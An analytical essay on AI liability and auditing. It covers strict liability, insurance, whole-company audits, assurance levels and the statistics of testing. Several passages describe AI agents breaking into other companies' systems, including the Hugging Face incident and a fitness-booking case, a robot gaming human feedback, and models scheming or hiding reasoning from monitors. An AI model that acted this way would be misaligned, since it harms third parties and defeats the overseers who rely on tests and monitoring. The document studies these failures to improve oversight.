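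The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Legislators could impose it instead. Constantin notes that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026.

Kahn lists three drawbacks. Strict liability might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

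Open models are vulnerable to liability because a company that publishes a model's weights earns little or nothing from most of the people who use them, and cannot monitor or withdraw their copies. It would be paying for harm it could not prevent. Meta raised a version of this objection to a Californian bill, arguing that many companies and people help to build an AI system. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* replies that nearly everybody uses AI through the website or app of the company that made it. That is a good answer for ChatGPT but not for open models. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open models to the same standards as closed ones and protect only genuine non-commercial research. University laboratories could then keep publishing, but a start-up that relies on a free model might lose it. Whether that would be a loss overall depends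 on how much good free models do that their publishers cannot charge for, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

Suppose a developer sells its model to a hundred makers of tax software and has to pay for every wrong tax return. It cannot check how each of them instructs the model, so it may prefer to stop supplying them and sell its own tax service. Contracts could prevent some of this if they required each software maker to reimburse the developer for errors the maker caused. Courts could also divide the damages. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share of the liability when their choices contribute to the harm.

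Whether strict liability would work at all depends on who gets hurt, how badly, and whether anybody finds out.

### People who never chose the product

Customers who keep losing their refunds will shop elsewhere, so a company has a reason to protect them even without the law. For the same reason, Trout expects insurers to add less when a product hurts its own buyers. But strangers can't take their business elsewhere. According to Axios, an Australian wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and the agent he asked for help allegedly broke into the booking software and took another person off the list. The customer got what he had asked for, while the person who lost the place had never agreed to deal with the agent.

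Supporters of liability can answer that it exists for cases like this, since third parties can sue. Weil worries more about harm to third parties than about how AI companies serve their customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #138 Part 2*, thinks chatbots probably could not survive if their makers had to pay whenever advice turned out badly. It would make sense to have different rules for harm to customers and harm to third parties, because a customer can weigh or ignore a chatbot's advice, while a company can't choose whether an agent breaks into it.

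Compensating victims does not fully answer the objection, though. Adding up benefits and harms can justify a product that helps a million customers a little and ruins a few strangers, and money cannot make stolen medical records private again. Society accepts this kind of trade-off with cars, which kill pedestrians who never chose to own one, but it also tests drivers and sets standards for brakes rather than relying on lawsuits alone.

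### Harm that no company could pay for

A company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose that a company worth $1 billion runs an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $1 million, because it would go bankrupt after losing its $1 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to society but only $500,000 to the company, so the company would not buy it at any price between the two. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Weil concedes that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker, and that if humans went extinct, no one would be left to sue.

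Weil proposes punitive damages. When a smaller accident shows that a company also risked a vast one, the court would make the company pay for both the accident and the risk. This works only if a smaller accident comes first and a court can estimate the size of a disaster that has not happened.

Insurance is the other main reply. If the company had to insure the whole $100 billion, the insurer would charge a premium roughly equal to the expected harm, and would lower it if the company bought the safeguard. A post from the Institute for Law & AI compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs her house also protects her neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street gains whenever a fire does not spread. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance is unlikely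 to have this effect without liability, because a company that never has to pay for harm has little to insure.

Insurers may be hard to find. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes them as pulling back from AI. The AI Frontiers guest essay *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout wants the government to require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. He has an interest in the answer because he works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but he also says that such an insurer is unlikely to appear on its own. Kierans and colleagues draw on the nuclear industry, where American law caps what operators must pay after an accident. That precedent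 gives limited support for relying on liability alone, because governments also license and inspect nuclear plants.

An insurer also has to set a price without a record of the worst disasters. A product with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has a 99% chance of avoiding one in its first year, so a clean first year hardly distinguishes it from a safe product. On this view, safety depends on expected harm, which one can estimate without waiting for a disaster, but the estimate has to come from facts about control, such as what the agent can reach, how quickly somebody would notice it misbehaving, and whether they could stop it. So for rare disasters, somebody who cares only about results needs much the same evidence as somebody who cares about control.

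Much of this disagreement is about how likely the disasters are. Sacks told CBS News, for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". If he is right, most AI harm will be small enough to pay for, so liability can deal with it. But if he is wrong, people will most need liability for disasters, where it is weakest because the harm is too large to pay for in full.

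### Harm that nobody traces, and the foreseeability paradox

Liability also fails if victims cannot tell who hurt them. In the refund example, suppose customers can trace only half of the wrong payments to the agent. Testing alone now costs the company $50,000 plus $100,000 in repayments, while testing and monitoring costs $120,000 plus $40,000. The company saves $10,000 by not monitoring, and 200 payments go wrong instead of 80. A court could correct this by doubling the damages, but it would have to know that half of the wrong payments had not been traced.

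Real incidents have been hard to trace. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face had by then contacted the FBI. The Philadelphia police marked the false murder tip as spam. Anthropic seems to have found the tip only months later, while reviewing its logs, and without those logs nobody could have been blamed for it.

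Lior replies that a court does not always have to look inside the model. If a self-driving car runs a red light, that alone may be enough to show fault. This helps victims who know which car hit them, but not a company that finds its files copied and does not know whose agent copied them.

Monitoring can increase a company's costs. If it exposes every wrong payment, the company's bill is $200,000, compared with $150,000 if the company doesn't monitor. Rane's foreseeability paradox is a broader version of the same problem. She argues that people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct because AI systems go wrong in ways that people do not. For example, one image classifier seemed good at recognising wolves but had learned to recognise the snow in the background of most of its wolf pictures. Only careful study reveals a flaw like that. Developers are best placed to do this study, but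 Rane argues that they currently have the least incentive to do it.

The law of negligence helps to explain why, because it generally makes people responsible only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. A developer that studies its product thoroughly may therefore produce evidence that it should have foreseen an accident, while one that never looked can say that nobody expected the behaviour. A developer can also blame the user. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system, Tesla argued that the driver should have stepped in, but the jury did not accept this.

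Rane's proposal is meant to discourage people from staying ignorant of an AI system's risks. Regulators would require AI systems to be tested before release and the results to be published. Courts would ask how responsibly each party had acted on what it knew or should have known. They would also presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do. A developer could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that independent testers had tried the system on a representative sample of its real uses.

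Strict liability would remove only part of the paradox. A developer that has to pay for an accident anyway gains nothing in court by not having foreseen it. But under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, as Weil describes it, people are liable for "all foreseeable harms" that arise from the danger, so lawyers could still argue about what was foreseeable. And no rule about fault gives a company a reason to uncover harm that nobody would otherwise trace to it. Companies can resist the incentive that the paradox describes. Anthropic went back through its logs, and developers have published a good deal of evidence against their own models.

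### Where results are a good enough guide

Judging by results suits products that do small, frequent and traceable harm, mostly to their own customers, and whose makers can afford to pay for it. *Acting with AI*, a 2026 paper on liability for agents, similarly treats strict or product liability as fitting well when an AI system works as a bounded tool, and less well when people and an agent share the planning over a longer period. A transcription program, for example, makes mistakes every day, so its maker soon knows how often, and a customer who finds a wrong word can usually replay the recording. It hardly matters that nobody can explain why the model got the word wrong. Judging by results also suits the refund agent, as long as something outside the agent limits what it can pay out.

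This view fails for an agent that can break into other companies' computers. The agent's worst failures may be rare, so a good record is weak evidence that they won't happen. The victims may be strangers who cannot tell whose agent it was, and the damage may exceed everything the developer owns. The prospect of having to pay afterwards therefore gives the developer too little reason to be careful, so somebody else has to check its precautions before anything goes wrong.

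## The view that the developer must be audited, not only the product tested

People who hold the third view want auditors to examine how a company trains its models, what it does with them before release, and how its staff decide that a model is safe enough to sell. They think that testing only the finished product, as regulators test new cars, comes too late and covers too little.

### Harm before release

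Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, points out that a faulty brake line is hardly a public concern until the car is on the road, but an AI system can do damage while its developer is still testing it, for example by reaching the internet from the developer's own computers. Korzekwa also doubts that anybody can yet judge a finished system reliably by watching it in tests. One of his examples is a simulated robot that was trained to grasp objects using people's feedback. It learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people giving the feedback.

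When Korzekwa wrote, serious harm before release was mostly a prediction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype not intended for release. A regulator could therefore have examined every product OpenAI sold without examining that model.

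Korzekwa thinks product rules may still be useful alongside other policies, but is reluctant to suggest what those policies should be. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies, because an auditor can be right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. Suppose an auditor finds that the refund agent never pays the wrong person. The company's own staff may be using another version that nobody showed her, one that has permission to change customers' bank details. Engineers may connect a new tool to the agent the week after she leaves. A thief may copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without any of the filters she tested. Thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading developers.

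These are reasons to examine the company, but the product still needs testing, because a company can keep excellent records of a bad decision. The reasons also apply to some companies more than others. If the refund agent's maker rents its model from another firm, it has no training process to examine, and an auditor has to go to the firm that trained the model to find out how it learned its behaviour. Brundage and colleagues propose audits for developers of general-purpose systems that are at most a year behind the best.

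### Examining the training run

Testing the final version of a model may also reveal less than testing earlier versions. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, makes this argument about scheming, by which it means an AI secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities from them. Tests of the final version would miss a scheming model only if the model both avoided blatant misbehaviour while its developers could catch it and reasoned too obscurely for researchers to work out how it would act in other situations. Earlier in training, the model may have been less careful and easier to understand.

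Apollo therefore wants outsiders to assess the training run itself, and suggests starting with copies of the model saved at different stages. The developer can run the outsiders' tests on these copies and send back the results, or let them query the copies directly and follow up on anything odd.

A deeper assessment would cover the training data, including the practice tasks, the rewards and the model's attempts. This can show whether training rewarded a bad habit, which nobody can tell from the copies alone. If a single faulty dataset taught the model to game its tests, the developer can remove it, but the repair is much harder if hundreds of practice tasks each encouraged the habit slightly. Apollo worries that a developer's staff will be under pressure to conclude that the problem is easy to fix.

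Apollo also wants to review the developer's decisions during training. Suppose the model behind the refund agent writes in its visible reasoning that it should tell graders whatever they want to hear. The developer adds some training examples with nicer-sounding reasoning and continues training. Doing this once is reasonable. But after twenty rounds, the developer may have taught the model to omit such thoughts from its visible reasoning without changing what it does, and the final version would do well in tests that rely on reading that reasoning. If the developer logged each warning sign and how it responded, an outsider could at least see how many times this had happened.

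The evidence so far is thin. Apollo thinks scheming is easier to spot during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. Nobody has yet seen a real schemer outside experiments, so nobody can check that these methods would catch one. We also don't know how many rounds of correction are too many. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, which gives it an interest in the answer. But developers could start running outsiders' tests on saved copies right away, and because the tests can run alongside training, Apollo does not expect them to delay releases.

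In September 2026, Apollo Research went further and called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who have the same access as a developer's employees. It argued that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Developers have tried something similar on a small scale. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic for a report by METR, a research organisation that studies what AI agents can do.

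An evaluator embedded at the developer could still miss a problem. OpenAI's own employees had at least as much access as an embedded evaluator would have had, and they missed the break-in while it was happening. An embedded evaluator would add most if her only job were to look for problems and nobody at the company could tell her to stop.

### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

An auditor with black-box access sees a model's answers and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The auditor can show that the model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability, for example to write a working cyberattack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that developers can provide a version without filters or refusals, so the auditor can see what the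 model would do if those safeguards failed. But the auditor cannot show with this access that the model lacks an ability, because a better prompt might bring it out.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities of its possible next words. Suppose the refund agent has a 1.9% chance of denying a particular valid claim. An auditor who sees only its answers could submit that claim 50 times and still have a 38% chance ($0.981^{50}$) of never seeing a denial. If she can see the probabilities, and a denial takes a single token, she can read off the 1.9% after one attempt, though she would still know nothing about claims she had not tried.

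With white-box access, an auditor can examine and change the model's internal activity, and train the model further to look for abilities that ordinary requests do not bring out. But she can see the numbers inside a model without understanding them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), methods for explaining how models work have fallen behind what models can do.

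Auditors can learn things from documents and interviews that they could not learn from any amount of access to the model, such as whether a manager overruled staff who objected to a release. Documents describe what the company says it does, so auditors also ask staff in different departments how they make decisions in practice. Auditors still have to test the model, because they cannot learn from documents and interviews how it will behave.

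### A white-box audit for bias

The claim that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues. They argued that full access lets auditors search for failures more widely and study the mechanisms behind them. In its summary of the paper, Apollo Research adds that knowing a model does the right thing for the right reason is more reassuring than only seeing it do the right thing.

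Casper and colleagues did not give a concrete method for such an audit. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, provide one and use it to look for bias. Suppose that a bank uses a language model to rate loan applicants, and an auditor wants to know whether the ratings depend on gender. A black-box tester would change "he" to "she" in some applications and compare the ratings. This can miss a model that guesses gender from other details, such as an applicant's occupation. The white-box audit works like this:

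1. The auditor feeds the model texts with more or less gendered language and finds the direction in its internal activity that corresponds to gender.
2. She takes loan applications and removes the explicit signs of gender, or makes them neutral.
3. While the model processes each application, she removes whatever gender signal it has picked up and puts in a chosen amount of her own.
4. She checks whether the rating changes as she varies that amount.

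The third step follows the formula

$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat{v}) + \lambda v$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the application at one layer of the model, $v$ is the gender direction, and $\hat{v}$ is the same direction scaled to length one. The amount of gender signal already present is $\rho$, and $\lambda$ is the amount the auditor adds, from −1 at one extreme to 1 at the other. If gender plays no part in the ratings, changing $\lambda$ should make almost no difference.

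Cyberey and colleagues tried this on four simulated tasks: judging trials, scoring credit, admitting students and diagnosing patients. The models' decisions consistently depended a good deal on protected attributes such as gender, even when the standard black-box test showed little or no bias. The researchers then confirmed the bias by changing the input texts in a different way.

That last check supports Casper and colleagues, but it also shows that a better black-box test could find what the standard one had missed. The auditors learned from white-box access that there was something to look for, but they had to know in advance to look for bias. An auditor worried that an agent might try to escape its sandbox would first have to find out how the model represents escaping, if it does so in any simple way, and these experiments did not cover that.

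### Four levels of assurance

Customers and regulators who read an audit report need to know how much the auditor checked and how much she took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets | What she could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
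| AAL-2 | Months | Some internals of the main systems; safety documents; records of decisions and past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in whatever she did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | All internals; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
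| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; checks on the computer chips; unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on what the company tells her. If the company reports that its refund agent denied 19 of 1,000 valid requests, she can run her own tests, but she accepts the company's account of how it tested the agent and why it released it. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, confirms that she has the same model the company sells, and checks whether managers followed their own rules for releasing it. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company is trying to deceive her. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to checking compliance with an arms control treaty, and suggest that the United States and China might need it for an agreement on AI safety.

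For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment in the necessary tools.

The case that best supports auditing whole companies is the prototype's attack on Hugging Face. An audit at AAL-1, the recommended minimum, covers only one system, so an AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT would not have included the prototype. An AAL-2 audit might have done better, because its auditors ask about earlier incidents, and OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. But the auditors would have learned of this only if somebody at OpenAI had recorded it and the auditors had asked for the right records.

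### The access outsiders get

In practice, outsiders often get less than AAL-1. They usually have days rather than weeks, and they often see only a model's outputs, sometimes with its chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies give this access voluntarily, as Apollo Research (2026) notes, and usually under private contracts. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access would suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation's result.

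The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident went deeper than most evaluations, and its terms are unusually well documented. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

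METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked METR to add. Most concerned what the agents did and why. The investigators could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, whether the company's own investigation was sound, or whether its planned repairs would be enough. They also did not look into how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material came from the last week.

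The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems directly. During the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, they received a much broader set, for a total of about 1,300. The extra time and data let them correct some mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name. They could not question the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had shut it down and, according to the company, its own researchers could not use it either.

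OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that, apart from cuts the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

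In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of dictating the terms of the audit and asked whether it had refused the investigators any information. The office also noted that other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on an abandoned German website. METR, however, praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly and called the exercise an excellent precedent, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

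OpenAI let outsiders see far more than the law required, and they learned a great deal about what the agents had done. But the agreement did not let them investigate why the safeguards failed or whether the repairs were adequate, which an audit of the developer would have covered. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it also wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

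### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access to their models. With enough access, a dishonest auditor could steal a model or learn how to get round its safeguards. Even the probabilities that grey-box access reveals can help somebody work out a model's size and design. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, matches kinds of access to the risks they create and calls for evaluators and cybersecurity researchers to collaborate more closely.

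Apollo's reply depends on the kind of secret. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so auditors can analyse it on the developer's computers while the developer limits how much they can copy out. But an auditor can remember a clever training technique that takes one sentence to describe, so companies have to protect secrets like that with confidentiality agreements, as they already do with their financial auditors. Charnock and colleagues would also give each auditor only the information her task requires.

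Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to answer them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, therefore argue that any arrangement must protect both sides' secrets. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where the auditor's tests can run on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

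### Who pays the auditor, and who can turn her away

An auditor paid by the company she examines may hesitate to upset it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a separate body to check auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

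These measures deal with money, but METR's experience suggests that an unpaid auditor can depend on a company too. METR needed OpenAI's permission for access, and it will need other companies' permission next time. A legal duty to admit auditors would solve more of this problem than changing who pays them. In his letter, Blumenthal argues for mandatory independent audits, which his bill would require. Even then, someone other than the developer would have to choose the auditor and decide what she could examine, because companies could otherwise pick the most lenient one.

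### Too few auditors and immature methods

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the number of auditors has to grow quickly without a fall in quality. Auditing a frontier developer requires an understanding of AI, computer security and how companies make decisions, and few people know all three. Firms could combine specialists in one team, and a firm that examines several developers can use what it learns at one to audit the next better. Cost is less of an obstacle, at least for the largest developers. OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of computing for six days' work, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit.

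AI can do some of the reading, but not yet reliably enough. METR's three investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for them to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a chart. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied about what it read, but was not confident that its investigators could tell.

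Methods may also fall further behind as models change. Blumenthal's letter says that OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as "less monitorable", and that researchers had warned its design could make a similar investigation harder. A developer that chooses such a design is partly responsible for how little an auditor can find out.

The best reply is that an auditor can do much of the work without understanding the model. An auditor can check today whether a test computer can reach the internet, whether an alarm reaches somebody who can stop a test, and how quickly that person responded last time. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the staff who were running the test that led to the attack, and an auditor could have looked for that weakness beforehand without knowing how the agents reasoned.

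### False reassurance

A passed audit may also make people trust a product more than they should. Brundage and colleagues give an example of what an AAL-1 auditor might conclude after three weeks: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." A customer could easily take this to mean that the system or the company is safe. The finding may be out of date within days.

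Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state its assurance level and assumptions, and its conclusions to lapse when an assumption no longer holds. This would help regulators and insurers, who have a reason to read the details, more than ordinary customers. It would matter most if governments gave audited companies immunity from lawsuits, as some have proposed. Unless the law limited that immunity to what the auditor had examined, a three-week test of one system could give a developer legal protection for all of its systems.

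## How much a finite number of tests can show

An auditor with full access and a cooperative developer still has to decide how many tests are enough. Suppose she sends the refund agent 10,000 requests and it handles every one correctly. The agent may still have a fault too rare to have turned up, but she can calculate how common such a fault could be.

### The rule of three

If the agent fails on a proportion $p$ of requests, it handles one request correctly with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent requests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would have given her a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she cannot rule out therefore satisfies

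$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a product that handles a million conversations a day, it gives these limits:

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
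| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If an agent handles a million tasks a day, 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 300 failures a day. To show that the agent fails less than once a day on average, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, she needs about 4.7 million in total, with no other failures.

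Tests are much better at measuring common failures than rare ones. If the agent wrongly denies 19 of 1,000 valid requests, its true rate of wrong denials is probably between 1.2% and 3%, which is precise enough for most business decisions.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the auditor draws them from the same mix of requests that customers will send, which is often untrue. It also fails when somebody is looking for the fault, because a fraudster who finds the one wording in a million that works can send it a thousand times a day.

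### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written decades ago by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines this problem for software whose failure could kill people. In one example, a system is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy at that failure rate would take, on average, more than a million years to produce one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

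Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, removing the first six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. But if that trend had continued, the engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the one-in-a-billion target, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures are found first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate by less.

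Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limit in a form that is easy to remember. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. By the same reasoning, an agent that has passed all of its 10,000 tests has an even chance of failing within its next 10,000 conversations. At a million conversations a day, it would have that many in less than 15 minutes.

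They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault. To be confident that the repaired program is as reliable as the old one, engineers have to run it for a long time again. This is a serious problem for AI developers, who often respond to a failed test by training the model further. Further training can change the model's answers to requests unrelated to the failure, so the tests it passed earlier become weaker evidence that it is reliable.

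A good development process does not remove the limit either. If a company's last ten models were all safe enough, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11-in-12 chance of being safe enough too. This estimate holds only if the new model resembles the old ones, but developers usually release a model because it can do something new. Auditors of a whole company therefore need more evidence than the past success of its process.

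The best-known application to AI concerns self-driving cars. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. The rule of three gives the lower end of that mileage range. According to the report, as quoted in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles.

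Waymo has since come close to that distance. By March 2026, its robotaxis had driven more than 220 million miles in five cities, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes, according to Quartz (2026). This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on those roads. But Waymo gathered much of this evidence while carrying passengers, and Kalra and Paddock had asked what a company could show before selling rides. The cars had also driven only on city roads that Waymo had already mapped.

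Waymo (2026) reports statistically significant reductions in injury crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. It also estimates that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A driver who averages 1.2 such crashes still has a 30% chance of having none, so even a perfect record in Atlanta would be weak evidence about the risk of the worst crashes.

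A contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. Engineers take many precautions before a car drives its first mile, so a more realistic calculation would measure how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. The criticism is fair, but it helps only if that earlier confidence is justified. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will typically run for a million hours essentially has to believe this before starting. An engineer may have good grounds for such a belief about a ten-line payment cap, but much weaker grounds for one about a model whose workings nobody can read.

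AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, and nobody dies when a test goes wrong. A large company could run three million short conversations. Agents are harder to test at that scale. If each task takes an hour, three million tasks would keep a thousand copies busy for about four months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

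### Why the same request can get different answers

The rule of three treats each test as one draw from the possible results. This suits AI products because the same request can produce different results. The most familiar cause is sampling, the random choice of each token. A developer who runs the model herself can make those choices repeatable by recording and reusing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, if everything else stays the same.

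The rounding differences caused by a server handling many requests together are harder to remove. The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, a computer calculates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A server would give the same answers again if it received exactly the same requests from all its users, but no user controls what the others send.

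A model's output can also change with the type and number of chips it runs on, even with random sampling turned off. An auditor using different chips than the developer's may therefore fail to reproduce the developer's results, even if neither has made a mistake. An earlier remedy did the arithmetic with more digits, which was slow. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a faster one that adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip.

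*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that these differences shift token probabilities, so they may also affect a model's performance when sampling is turned back on.

Agents face more variation because web pages and databases change and tools sometimes take too long to reply. Hydari and Iqbal also point to the text that the product assembles before each call to the model. This text may include documents from a search and memories of past conversations, so the model can receive a different input even when the customer types the same words.

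The provider may also replace the model. Hydari and Iqbal list the model version and the way a service routes requests among the conditions that a customer usually cannot fix by setting a seed. If the refund agent's maker rents its model and the provider updates it without saying so, last week's 10,000 clean tests were run on a version of the agent that is no longer in use. The maker can check for such changes by running the same 300 requests every day. It would probably notice a change that broke 1% of requests, but not one that broke one in 100,000.

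### How often to repeat a test

Because answers vary, a tester who tries a request once and sees no failure may have been lucky. A prompt that fails 1% of the time will still pass ten repeats in a row about 90% of the time, since $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$. The tester would need 299 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which matches the rule of three's estimate of about 300.

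The number of repeats also affects how consistent a product looks. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gives the example of a system that returns one label 90% of the time and a different label 10% of the time. Three runs would all give the same label 73% of the time, but eight runs would do so only 43% of the time. A company could make its agent look more reliable than a competitor's by repeating each test fewer times.

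How consistent an agent appears also depends on whether testers compare its decisions or its tool use. Khatchadourian ran agents repeatedly on invented financial cases and compared both. On one set of 50 data problems, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 recorded the same decision in all three runs for 84% of the problems, but used the same tools in the same order for only 26%.

Sometimes that difference is harmless, as when an agent looks up two facts in the opposite order. But in one case, where a trade had a negative price, the agent decided to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a human only in the first. A tester who compared only the final decisions would have called the agent consistent.

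An auditor who can run 10,000 tests could send 10,000 different requests once each, or 1,000 requests ten times each. To estimate the overall failure rate, she should usually send different requests, because ten answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If the agent gave the same answer every time, she would learn no more from ten repeats than from one. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would then be 0.3%, instead of the 0.03% she could get from 10,000 different requests. Repeats are more useful once she has found a worrying request and wants to know how often the agent fails on it.

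### Replaying a decision

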